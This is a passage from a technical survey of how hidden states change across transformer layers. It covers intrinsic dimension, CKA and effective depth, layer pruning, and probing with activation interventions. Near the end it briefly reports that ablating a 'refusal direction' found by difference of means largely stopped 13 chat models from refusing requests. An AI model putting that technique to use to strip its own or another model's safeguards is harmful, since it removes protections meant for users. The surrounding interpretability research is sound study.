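Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that none of these curves can show the true intrinsic dimension. Their argument is about Lipschitz maps, which never stretch distances by more than a fixed factor. Such a map can flatten a sheet into a line, but it can't turn the sheet into a solid. If every layer is Lipschitz, the dimension can't rise from one layer to the next.

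For a point x, let p(r) be the probability that a randomly drawn input lies within distance r of x. The pointwise dimension at x is the limit of ln p(r) / ln r as r shrinks to zero. If p(r) is proportional to rᴰ, this limit is D. TwoNN, the maximum-likelihood estimator and GRIDE all estimate this quantity.

Now apply a layer f. Every input within r/L of x ends up within r of f(x). If q(r) is the probability of an output within r of f(x), then

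q(r) ≥ p(r/L)

When p(r) = rᴰ, the right-hand side is rᴰ/Lᴰ. The constant Lᴰ does not affect the limit, so the output's dimension is at most D. The proof for the general case follows the same steps.

Most parts of a neural network are Lipschitz. Dot-product attention is Lipschitz only if its inputs are bounded. In Llama they are, because RMSNorm limits the length of the vectors that enter attention.

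Researchers already knew that neighbour-based estimates are too low in high dimensions, and often treated them as lower bounds. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points evenly from balls of known dimension and found that TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator underestimated the dimension by more as it increased. Placing the same ball in a space with more dimensions barely changed the estimates.

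The underlying problem is that points in high dimensions have few close neighbours. Halving the typical distance between neighbours takes about a million times as many points in 20 dimensions, and about 10¹⁵ times as many in 50. A high-dimensional ball also has most of its volume near its surface (in 50 dimensions, 92% is in the outer 5% of the radius), so many neighbourhoods extend past the edge, where there are no points.

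An estimate that is too low could still rank the layers correctly, but not if it rises from one layer to the next while the true dimension never does. Schulte and Rügamer found rising estimates in convolutional image networks, vision transformers, and the language models Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Estimating the dimension separately for each category of image didn't remove the rise.

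### How far the argument reaches

The theorem applies most directly when each measured representation is a function of the one before it, as in the convolutional networks, where one layer's whole output determines the next layer's. In a language model, the last token's hidden state also depends on the earlier rows of the activation matrix, so the theorem applies less directly to it.

If a set of 20-token texts all end in "the", their last-token vectors at layer 0 in Llama are identical, so the dimension is 0. After the first attention layer, the vectors differ because the contexts differ. Even if the contexts varied continuously, the last token's true dimension could rise from 0 without contradicting the theorem.

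Under the theorem, the cloud of whole 20-by-4,096 activation matrices still can't gain dimensions from one layer to the next. The last row can't have a higher dimension than that cloud had at the layer before, but it can start far below this limit and rise as attention copies information into it. The same is true of an average over tokens and of the special summary token that Schulte and Rügamer recorded in vision transformers. A rising curve for any of these does not by itself contradict the theorem.

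Their second argument is specific to text and leads to a stronger conclusion. Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows roughly 10¹⁰² sequences of 20 tokens, so each layer can produce only finitely many last-token states from such sequences. A small enough ball around any of these states contains no other state. The pointwise dimension is therefore 0 at every layer, and Schulte and Rügamer extend the proof to prompts of any finite length.

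If "intrinsic dimension" means this limit, estimates of 10 or 40 for text are wrong. But the limit leaves out structure at larger distances. A printed photograph consists of separate dots, which have dimension 0, yet locating something in it takes two coordinates. The estimators work at the distances between sampled texts, where a language model's activations could have similar structure.

The limit can also be misleading for continuous inputs. With D = 2 and L = 10, the inequality above allows ln q(r) / ln r to be as high as 2.33 at r = 10⁻⁶ and 2.02 at r = 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The bound gets close to 2 only at distances too small for any dataset to reach. A network can therefore fold a low-dimensional cloud so tightly that it fills more dimensions at the scale of the data, as crumpling does to paper. The argument shows that the curves do not track the dimension in the strict sense, but they may still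 measure a useful dimension at larger scales.

### What the curves may measure instead

The estimates depend only on ratios of distances, so the curve changes only when those ratios change. Schulte and Rügamer found that in the early layers of their language models, the distances to nearer and farther neighbours grew by similar amounts, which brought the ratios closer to 1 and raised the estimates. In later layers, the distances to farther neighbours grew slightly faster, and the estimates fell.

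They link this to the growing length of the hidden states. Growth alone is not enough to raise the estimate, because doubling every distance leaves all the ratios unchanged. The layer must also separate texts in new directions. For example, if a text's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1.0 and 1.1, the estimated dimension is about 10.5. If a layer also moves every pair of texts apart by 1 unit in perpendicular directions, Pythagoras' theorem gives new distances of 1.41 and 1.49, and the estimate rises to about 20.

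Two other explanations fitted the data poorly. The width is the same at every layer, so it can't produce a rise and fall. The average cosine similarity between last-token states was also nearly the same across layers, at about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia.

The matrix entropy of the centred dataset matrix matched the estimated dimension most closely. Both rose in the early layers and fell later, and their curves were also similar in image models. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest that the dimension estimates reflect how evenly variance is spread over linear directions. The dataset's entropy rises in layers where the entropy of individual texts often drops, because the dataset contains only last tokens and so leaves out the first token's massive activation.

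The match between the curves is good evidence that they share a cause, but it doesn't make the two measures equivalent. In the Pythia models, the number of directions needed for 99% of the variance grew with the width, while TwoNN's estimate did not. The 99% count includes many weak directions that barely affect entropy, which may explain some of the difference. A direct test would be to apply TwoNN to random points from a normal distribution with the same variances as the activations. If the estimate stayed the same, there would be no need to assume a curved surface.

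Several findings hold whichever interpretation is right. Neighbour-based estimates of dimension for last tokens rise and then fall across layers in many models, and this pattern appears with different estimators and at different scales. The peak develops during training and largely disappears when the words are shuffled, whereas shuffling has the opposite effect within a single text. Any theory of what the middle layers do has to explain these changes in the distances between activations.

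An estimate of 20 does not mean that a layer represents 20 features, since features can share directions, or that only 20 directions affect the next token. It also does not mean that 20 linear coordinates could replace each activation with little loss. In the wider Pythia models, keeping 99% of the variance in the last tokens' activations took on the order of 1,000 linear coordinates.

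## How do activations change with depth, and is all the depth used?

Two layers can have the same dimension but arrange a set of texts in completely different ways, so researchers measure how activations change with depth by comparing layers directly. Many of these comparisons suggest that late layers change the hidden state less than early ones do, which has led researchers to debate whether large models need all their layers.

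### Comparing two layers with CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares two dataset matrices H and H′. Both contain the same texts in the same order, and both have their average row subtracted. Then

CKA(H, H′) = ‖H′ᵀH‖² / (‖HᵀH‖ · ‖H′ᵀH′‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is also the cosine similarity between the two Gram matrices, with each written out as one long list of numbers. It is therefore high if the pairs of texts with large dot products at one layer also have large dot products at the other.

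Suppose four texts have the states (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If the next layer sets every second coordinate to zero, HᵀH has 2 and 2 on its diagonal, while H′ᵀH′ and H′ᵀH both have 2 and 0. CKA is then 4 / (√8 · 2), or 0.71. If the layer instead rotates all four states by 90 degrees, CKA is 1, because the dot products between the states stay the same.

CKA ignores rotations, even ones that matter a great deal to the model. In the example, a neuron that reads the first coordinate would respond to the first two texts before the rotation and to the other two after it. CKA also squares variances, so a change in a low-variance direction hardly affects it, even if that direction is important for predicting the next token.

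### Why accumulated states look alike

The state after layer 20 contains everything that the first 19 layers wrote, so it should resemble the state after layer 19 even if layer 20 does something new. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, calculated how much similarity to expect. They reduce the CKA values of a model with L layers to one number, the effective depth:

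D = L / (1 + 2 · Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k))

Here ρ(k) is the average CKA between layers that are k apart, and the sum runs over k from 1 to L − 1. D equals 1 divided by the average entry of the L-by-L table of CKA values, in which each layer has a similarity of 1 with itself. D is 1 if all layers are the same by this measure and L if the CKA between every two different layers is 0.

Now take a model with three layers and ignore the embedding. Suppose the layer updates f₁, f₂ and f₃ vary equally across texts and are uncorrelated with one another. The states are f₁, f₁ + f₂ and f₁ + f₂ + f₃. States i and j, with i the earlier one, share i updates. This makes the numerator of CKA proportional to i² and the denominator to i · j, so their similarity is i/j. Layers 1 and 2 have a similarity of 1/2, layers 2 and 3 of 2/3, and layers 1 and 3 of 1/3. The average for neighbouring layers is 7/12, and

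D = 3 / (1 + 2 · (2/3 · 7/12 + 1/3 · 1/3)) = 3 / 2 = 1.5

The same reasoning for L layers gives

D = 2L / (L + 1)

which is always below 2. For 32 layers it is 1.94. A model could have hundreds of layers, each adding entirely new information, and its effective depth would still be less than 2.

Gahtan and colleagues measured the effective depth of sixteen models with 6 to 64 layers, using average hidden states from 10,000 web passages. In fifteen of the models, it was 20 to 44% below the reference value.

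| Model | Layers | Reference | Effective depth | Gap below reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 1.92 | 1.42 | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.47 | 24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.15 | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 1.97 | 1.34 | 32% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 1.96 | 2.30 | −18% |

Gemma-3-12B is the exception, apparently because its hidden states at the first position are very long. When every token's state was scaled to length 1 before averaging, all sixteen models were 30 to 45% below the reference.

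According to the paper, most of the reduction from 32 layers to an effective depth of one or two comes from summation, so the low value doesn't mean that the model uses only one or two layers. Random weights also give values in this range. Effective depth is 1.47 for Llama-3.1-8B with trained weights and about 1.1 with random ones, but 1.1 for Qwen3.5-4B with trained weights and 1.5 with random ones, so training can raise or lower it. Among five Qwen3.5 models, those with the lowest effective depth relative to their number of layers tended to score highest on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge (r = −0.90), although the models also differed in size and depth.

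The gap below the reference contains some information about the layers. Allowing for the measured sizes of the updates and for the embedding did not remove it, but allowing for correlations between updates more than accounted for it in all sixteen models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the updates of neighbouring layers had an average CKA of 0.81. These updates are correlated only in a weak sense, because CKA ignores rotations. If one layer writes a text's sentiment along one direction and the next writes it along a perpendicular direction, their updates have a CKA of 1, even though a later layer could use the two separately.

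In a small 12-layer model, the researchers also multiplied the residual stream by a fixed factor at every sub-layer. A factor of 0.75 left the effective depth almost unchanged. A factor of 0.25 nearly tripled it, but the model then learned little more than how common each character was. Similar states at neighbouring layers may therefore help make deep transformers trainable.

### How much each layer adds

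Looking at the updates themselves avoids the effect of accumulation. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) divided the length of each layer's update by the length of the state it was added to. In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers.

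The direction of the updates changed at about the same depth. For most of the first half, updates had a negative cosine similarity with the existing state, which suggests that layers were partly erasing it. From the middle onwards the similarity was positive, so layers were strengthening the existing state. As the paper notes, an update that erases one feature and writes another can have the same cosine similarity as an update that only erases.

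Later layers make smaller relative updates partly because each layer's output is added to a running sum. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives that if every layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the state after L layers has a length of about √L, because the squared lengths add up. A perpendicular update of length 1 turns the state by 14 degrees after 16 layers, when its length is 4, but by only 7 degrees after 64 layers, when its length is 8. Later layers must therefore write longer vectors to have as much influence as the first ones. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that weight decay discourages this because it penalises the large weights required.

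Wenfang Sun and colleagues named this problem the "curse of depth" in 2025. They argued that the growing variance of the residual stream makes deep layers approach identity mappings, which return their input unchanged. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) repeats the argument for random Gaussian weights and activations, and reports that layers became less effective as its models got deeper. But the square-root rule predicts a gradual decline, so it doesn't explain the sudden drop at the middle of Llama.

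Fernando and Guitchounts examined how close layers are to an identity mapping by calculating each layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the layer's input changes its output. In Llama-3.1-8B, they took the input directions that each layer amplifies most and scored how well these line up with the output directions the layer turns them into. An identity mapping would score 1. The score rose from 0.04 in an early layer to 0.70 near the end, but after they subtracted the part due to the residual connection, the score stayed below about 0.20 at every layer. Late layers therefore look close to the identity because the copied input outweighs what they add, which is itself no closer to a copy of the input than what early layers add.

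Attempts to fix the imbalance have had mixed results. Sun and colleagues proposed dividing the normalised input of layer l by √l, which slows the growth of the stream. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that this method did not discernibly increase the use of later layers, but that models that started shallow and gained layers during training did use their later layers more. Extra layers can also stop helping an ordinary pre-norm model. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes an alternative design, reports an experiment in which a pre-norm model's loss stopped improving beyond 256 layers and was worse at 512. Those depths are several times greater than those of the models discussed here, so the result doesn't show that the last layers of these models are useless.

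### Skipping and removing layers

A small update can still be essential, so researchers also skip layers and measure what changes. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time on maths problems and measured how much each later layer's update changed. The later updates changed a lot when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model, but little when it was in the second half. However, layers in the second half were about as important as earlier ones for predicting the next token.

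They then skipped a layer only at earlier positions and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half of the network now made almost no difference, apart from a few layers near the top. They conclude that late layers refine the current prediction and do not compute intermediate results that later tokens reuse. The architecture accounts for some of the decline in the effect on later predictions, because a state can influence later positions only through attention in the layers above it, and late layers have few layers above them. That does not explain why the layers directly above a skipped one also changed so little.

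Researchers had already removed layers from smaller transformers such as BERT to reduce the compute needed to run them, and several studies in 2024 applied the idea to large language models. *ShortGPT* (2024) scored each layer by how much it changed the direction of the hidden state and removed the lowest-scoring ones. The pruned models kept up to about 90% of their performance with about 25% fewer parameters. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) removed the block of n layers whose input and output had the smallest angle between them, then trained the model briefly to recover performance. As n increased, accuracy on MMLU stayed fairly level until a threshold, then fell to the level of guessing. The threshold was 45 to 55% of layers removed for Llama 2 models, 35% for Mistral 7B and about 20% for the Qwen models.

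Loss on ordinary text still rose steadily with each layer removed, and performance on the two reasoning tests dropped after any removal, so the results did not show that half the layers did nothing. Gromov and colleagues suggested that early layers store most of the knowledge, while deeper ones are important for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

Later work also finds that different tasks depend on different layers, but it doesn't support a simple division of the network by depth. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that early layers matter most for predicting given text and retrieving information, and middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning and generating answers. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), removing certain single layers sharply reduced scores on maths problems (GSM8K) and programming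 tasks (HumanEval+). These critical layers were at different depths in Qwen and Mistral, and removing some early layers in Qwen or some deeper layers in Llama had little effect.

Removing layers especially harms long chains of reasoning. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) found that removing even very few layers could prevent a model from benefiting from longer reasoning, although its scores on knowledge tests held up. The damaged models often got stuck repeating themselves, and a small amount of fine-tuning recovered little of the loss.

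Small, general damage to the model could cause these failures, so they do not prove that the missing layer performed a reasoning step. A multiple-choice question needs one correct token, but a written solution may need several hundred. If a damaged model has a 99% chance of avoiding a serious error at each token, it has only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 tokens without one.

Robustness to layer removal is just as hard to interpret. Removing a layer gives the next one an input it never received in training, so the damage can come from this mismatch as well as from the lost computation. Later layers can also compensate for the missing one, as the self-repair experiments showed. A single score for the whole model can mislead too. *DepthBench* (2026) points out that the first few layers matter so much in almost every architecture that they can hide differences among the rest.

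### Do harder problems use more layers?

If later layers build on the results of earlier ones, a problem with more steps should need more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by how strongly each layer affects later tokens. The score did not increase for harder maths problems or for questions that required the model to combine more facts. They also trained linear maps to predict the states of the 48-layer Qwen2.5 14B from those of the 28-layer 1.5B model. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers. As with CKA, which ignores rotations, a close match under a linear map does not show that the two models computed their states in the same way.

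*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended the comparison to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It defined effective depth as the layer where updates switch from erasing the state to strengthening it. In the 64-layer models, this was around layer 43 to 46. The unrelated CKA measure of the same name gave 1.34 for another 64-layer Qwen model. The relative position of the switch showed no clear trend with model size or test difficulty, and training models to write long chains of reasoning did not move it later. Such models can do more computation by writing more tokens, since each new token gets another pass through all the layers.

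The measure is not very reliable, as the paper acknowledges. A second version, based on the layer where intermediate predictions come close to the final one, put one 28-layer model's effective depth at layer 1 on GSM8K but at layers 20 and 24 on two other tests.

Both studies averaged over all the tokens of an answer, many of which may be easy to predict. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, instead used family stories in which the answer is a single token. For example, if Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, the model must complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". Each answer required combining 2 to 10 relationships. They applied the unembedding to the states after each layer to see when the correct answer appeared.

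In most small models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for every story length. In some larger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it began to rise several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. This is limited evidence that harder problems use more depth, because the larger models also got more of the easy stories right, and a rise to a higher accuracy can become visible at an earlier layer.

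In a second experiment, which doesn't depend on reading out the answer, Curth and colleagues changed one relationship in a story, then restored the original hidden state at one position and layer to see whether the original prediction returned. This shows at which layers information about the relationship moves to the final token. The transfer generally took more layers in longer stories, and this effect was clearer in models fine-tuned on the task. Csordás and colleagues likewise found that small models trained from scratch on maths used more depth for later steps of a calculation. Transformers can therefore learn to use more layers for harder problems, but they seem to learn this only to a small extent in ordinary pretraining.

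### How states approach their final state

Researchers can also study late layers by tracking how each state approaches its final state. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, recorded the last token's state after every block for 1,024 passages in each of six models. At each layer, they counted each passage's competitors, the other passages whose final states were closer to its current state than its own final state was.

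From the first layer onwards, a state was closer to its own final state than to the average alternative. But in five of the six models, hundreds of alternatives remained competitive through much of the network when the researchers used ordinary distance. The early closeness was weaker but still present when they compared only passages ending in the same token, so the last token alone does not explain it.

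Direction and distance gave different pictures of the same layers. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, states turned towards their final direction in the middle layers while their distance from the final state hardly changed. If a state has length r, its final state has length R, and the cosine similarity between them is c, then

(distance / R)² = (r/R)² + 1 − 2c · (r/R)

With r/R = 0.2 and c = 0.1, the distance is exactly R. With r/R = 0.8 and c = 0.4, it is still R, although the state is now four times as long and much better aligned. A flat distance curve therefore does not show that layers are idle.

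States also do not move in a straight line. If a state moved straight to its final state, competitors could drop out but never appear, because the difference between its squared distances to a competitor and to its own destination would change at a constant rate, and its own destination would be closer at the end. A similar argument holds for cosine similarity. Mudarisov and colleagues found that new competitors did appear under cosine similarity, even over layers where the total number was falling. Layers therefore do more than move each state steadily closer to a destination fixed at the start.

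Their mathematical model also explains how gradual changes can look sudden. Suppose the final states of other passages point in random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. If a state's cosine similarity with its own final state is 0.03, about 17% of the others (175 of 1,023) are closer to it. At a similarity of 0.1, only about one is closer. A sharp fall in a curve is therefore weak evidence that the layers have started doing something different.

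### Which layer's states are most useful?

The best vector for a text often comes from an intermediate layer rather than the last one. Skean and colleagues tested every layer of several models on 32 embedding tasks, such as classifying texts and grouping similar ones. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. Using the best intermediate layer improved results by 2 to 16% on average, depending on the model, and that layer was often around the middle. The pattern also appeared in Mamba and BERT, so it does not require a decoder-only transformer.

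Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the 32 tasks on larger decoder-only models and found the best results between 25 and 75% of the way through the network. When they applied the unembedding to intermediate states to predict the next token, however, perplexity fell from over 10,000 in early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end, and in several models it improved fastest in the last layers.

They also found that, on the same multiple-choice science questions, linear classifiers trained on hidden states did best in the middle layers and worse afterwards. Accuracy with the model's own unembedding improved little until about halfway through the layers, then rose. The middle layers can therefore contain information that a trained classifier can use but that the unembedding can't yet turn into the right token. The later layers are still needed even when a middle layer gives good embeddings,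 because they prepare the state for a different task, producing that token.

### Proposed phases

Several researchers have tried to organise these findings into phases. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposed four stages after removing single layers and swapping neighbouring ones in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original predictions, except when the change involved the first layer, which ruined performance. Swapping the last two layers in Pythia was similarly harmful. Swapping middle layers did less damage than removing them, which suggests that their exact order matters less than their presence.

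In the first stage, attention to nearby tokens combines the parts of words and names. The model then builds features that depend on context, turns them into predictions starting about halfway through its layers, and finally suppresses unlikely tokens. Lad and colleagues note that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that stages can overlap.

In the three-phase theory from Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, layers mix information between tokens in the first 20% of the network, compress it from 20% to 85%, and refine it in the last 15%. For a 32-layer model, the boundaries would be at about layers 6 and 27. The massive activation on the first token marks the start of compression, and its relative decline marks the end. Attention patterns partly fit this description. Heads attend widely in early layers, focus on the first token in the middle, and often attend to the current or previous token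 near the end.

| Study | Main evidence | Where behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | Layer removal, attention and intermediate predictions | Early layers, about 50%, and the last layers |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | First token's length and attention patterns | Up to 20%, and about 85% |
| Csordás and colleagues | Updates and layer skipping in Llama 3.1 70B | About 50% |
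| Hu and colleagues | Sign of the updates' similarity to the state | Mostly 56 to 75% |
| Fernando and Guitchounts | Jacobians of Llama-3.1-8B | About 16% and 62% |

The evidence for a separate start and end is better than the evidence for a compressed middle. As earlier sections explained, the drop in entropy that defines the middle phase comes largely from one long row, and the intrinsic dimension of last-token states peaks in the same range of layers. In some models, the mixing phase lasts only one layer.

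Attention sinks may reduce mixing after about the first 20% of layers, but an experiment by Csordás and colleagues conflicts with the claim that mixing stops there. In Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced one token's state at a given layer with an average state and measured how much the answer changed. On an arithmetic problem, all the tokens remained important until about the middle of the network, so later positions must still have been drawing information from them.

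Most of the other studies place an important change between 50 and 75% of the model's depth, where the three-phase theory has no boundary. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues noticed that predictions start to improve late in their middle phase, but did not make this a separate phase because no change in massive activations marks it. Their boundaries are therefore a more reliable guide to the first token's hidden state and the attention it receives than to what the model computes about the rest of the text.

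## What can be decoded from a layer, and does the model use it?

When researchers report that a middle layer contains a property of a text, they usually mean that a small trained model, called a probe, can predict the property from the layer's hidden states. A probe can succeed even if the rest of the network doesn't use the property. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the hidden states and observe the output.

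### Linear probes

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the d numbers in a hidden state h:

score = w · h + b

Training chooses the weights w and the offset b to fit labelled examples. For a numeric property, such as a person's birth year, the score is the prediction. For a yes-or-no property, a logistic function turns the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). With w = (1, −2) and b = 0, the hidden state (3, 1) gets a score of 1 and a probability of 0.73. Only the state's projection onto w affects the score, so the probe identifies one direction.

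To compare layers, researchers leave the model unchanged, train a separate probe on each layer's states, and plot each probe's accuracy on texts left out of training. The test texts must be new because a probe for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,097 adjustable numbers, enough to fit almost any labels on a few thousand texts perfectly.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) shows a typical curve for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model had to call statements true or false, sometimes under instructions to lie. The accuracy of probes that predicted its answer rose from chance in the early layers to a plateau near layer 21. Long and colleagues (2025) had found that probe accuracy peaked near the same layer in this model, and around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

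Some probes are equally accurate at every layer, so their accuracy gives no information about depth. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe that distinguished two types of task was 100% accurate at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, apparently because the tasks used different words. The accuracy of a second probe, given only the projection onto one chosen direction, varied with depth. It reached 100% at layer 5, where changing the states along that direction also had its largest effect. The study compared this direction with 22 random ones, since some of those might also separate the tasks.

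### Hidden states almost always identify the text

A more basic problem is that nearly everything about a text is present in its last hidden state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, with probability 1, a decoder-only transformer gives different prompts different final states at the last token. A map with this property is called injective. The theorem has several conditions:

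- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- The model's functions are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that includes softmax and GELU but not functions with a corner.
- The starting weights come from a continuous random distribution, such as a normal distribution.
- Training consists of finitely many steps of gradient descent, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between two prompts' final states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a line has no area. They construct one choice of weights that separates the two prompts, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same final state. They then show that gradient descent can't map a region of possible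 weights into a set with no volume, so the result still holds after training.

Two prompts can still collide if someone deliberately gives two tokens the same embedding. The theorem as stated covers plain and mini-batch gradient descent, but most language models are trained with Adam. It also does not account for rounding, so tests on real models are important. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six models and found no collisions, using a threshold of 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. They also appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states. For a vocabulary the size of Gemma 3's, that gives 343 billion pairs, and again none collided.

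They then recovered prompts from hidden states with an algorithm that works from left to right, trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the recorded state. It reconstructed all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds on average. It needs the states at every position of a layer, and no efficient way to recover a prompt from the last state alone is known yet. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that transformers are invertible only in a restricted sense. Normalisation, for example, maps many vectors to the same output, so recovery depends on knowing that the input was a sequence of tokens.

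In principle, someone with unlimited computing power could work out any property of a text from its last state, including how often the letter "e" occurs. A probe measures how easily a simple function can extract the property. If the probe's accuracy rises between layers 5 and 20, the later layers have made the property easier to extract. They can't have added information about the text, because the states at layer 5 already determined the text.

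### Memorisation and correlated properties

Because hidden states identify words, a probe can also learn a task by memorising each word's label. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this with a meaningless control task. To test a part-of-speech probe, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 categories, so "dog" might always be labelled a preposition. A probe can learn such labels only word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

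| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the MLP is much better at memorising. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. In ELMo, an older language model with recurrent layers, linear probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may therefore be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

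*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. The control task gives each word a fixed random label, so a representation that makes word identity easy to read also makes the task easy. The paper's method, which probes a model by prompting it, scored 74% on a control task even though other tests suggested that the method could learn little by itself. Selectivity is therefore more useful for comparing probes on the same states than as an absolute measure.

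The right control depends on which shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would help if copied into another run. Early states helped more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The study therefore also trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes trained on real labels had an AUC 0.284 higher on average than the control probes, so they had learned more than position.

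A probe may also detect a property that merely correlates with the one it was trained to predict. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that prompt length alone predicts better than chance whether a model's code will pass its tests. The probe's signal remained after controlling for length, but it could still come from other properties that correlate with correctness.

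*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested for one such shortcut. Its probes had to identify who leaves in sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave" (John) and "John told Mary to leave" (Mary). The verb determines the answer, so a probe could memorise verbs. When each probe was tested only on verbs missing from its training data, accuracy on "promised"-type sentences fell from 100% to 89% for probes reading the verb's hidden state in Qwen3-14B Instruct. In the six smaller models, the best probes lost at least 30 percentage points, which suggests that much of their accuracy came from recognising verbs.

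### Predicting the activation instead

Even without these problems, the accuracies of two probes are hard to compare. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) identified the speaker from the states of the speech model wav2vec2 with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The two tasks differ in difficulty and number of categories, so these accuracies don't show that the speaker has more influence on the states.

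They therefore reverse the direction of prediction. Their encoding probe uses regression to predict the hidden state from a list of known properties, and they measure the share of the variance it leaves unexplained. They then remove one property, refit the regression and measure how much this share rises. The rise reflects only what the property adds beyond the others, which controls for correlations between the listed properties.

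For example, suppose hidden states have the form (10a, b), where a and b are unrelated properties that each equal 1 or −1 equally often. An ordinary probe can decode both perfectly. An encoding probe that uses both explains all the variance in the hidden states. Removing a from the encoding probe leaves about 99% of the variance unexplained, while removing b leaves only about 1%.

In wav2vec2, speech sounds and acoustic properties contributed more to the states than speaker identity did, although the decoding accuracies might suggest the opposite. After the model was trained to identify speakers, a probe could still decode speech sounds from its top layers, but these sounds explained almost none of the variance. In BERT, grammatical properties contributed to the states even when the regression included word meanings, although word meanings contributed more.

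Shen and colleagues note that the results depend on which properties the researcher lists and how many numbers describe each one. The method also doesn't show what the model uses. If a later neuron in the example read only the second coordinate, only the property that accounts for 1% of the variance would matter.

### Three ways to change a hidden state

Interventions directly test whether the model uses the information decoded from a layer. Researchers run the model up to that layer, alter the hidden state at one or more positions, run the remaining layers, and compare the output with that of an unaltered run.

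Activation patching replaces a hidden state with the one from a different text. Researchers can also swap only the component along a direction v of length 1:

h′ = h + (v · h_source − v · h) v

where h_source is the state from the other text. If v = (1, 0), h = (2, 5) and h_source = (7, 1), the new state is (7, 5).

Directional ablation removes a direction by projection:

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

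With h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 1), the dot product is 7 and ‖w‖² is 2, so the formula subtracts 3.5 from each coordinate and gives (−0.5, 0.5). The formula gives every new state a dot product of 0 with w, so a linear probe with weights w gives every text the same score. A different probe might still decode the property from the remaining directions. Barez and colleagues describe a method that repeatedly trains a new probe and removes its direction.

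Steering adds a multiple of a direction:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the state the opposite way. The direction can come from a probe's weights, but a common choice is the difference of means, which is the average state for texts with the property minus the average for texts without it. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues used this method to find a direction for refusing requests in 13 open chat models. Removing that direction largely stopped the models from refusing.

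### Tracing a fact through the layers

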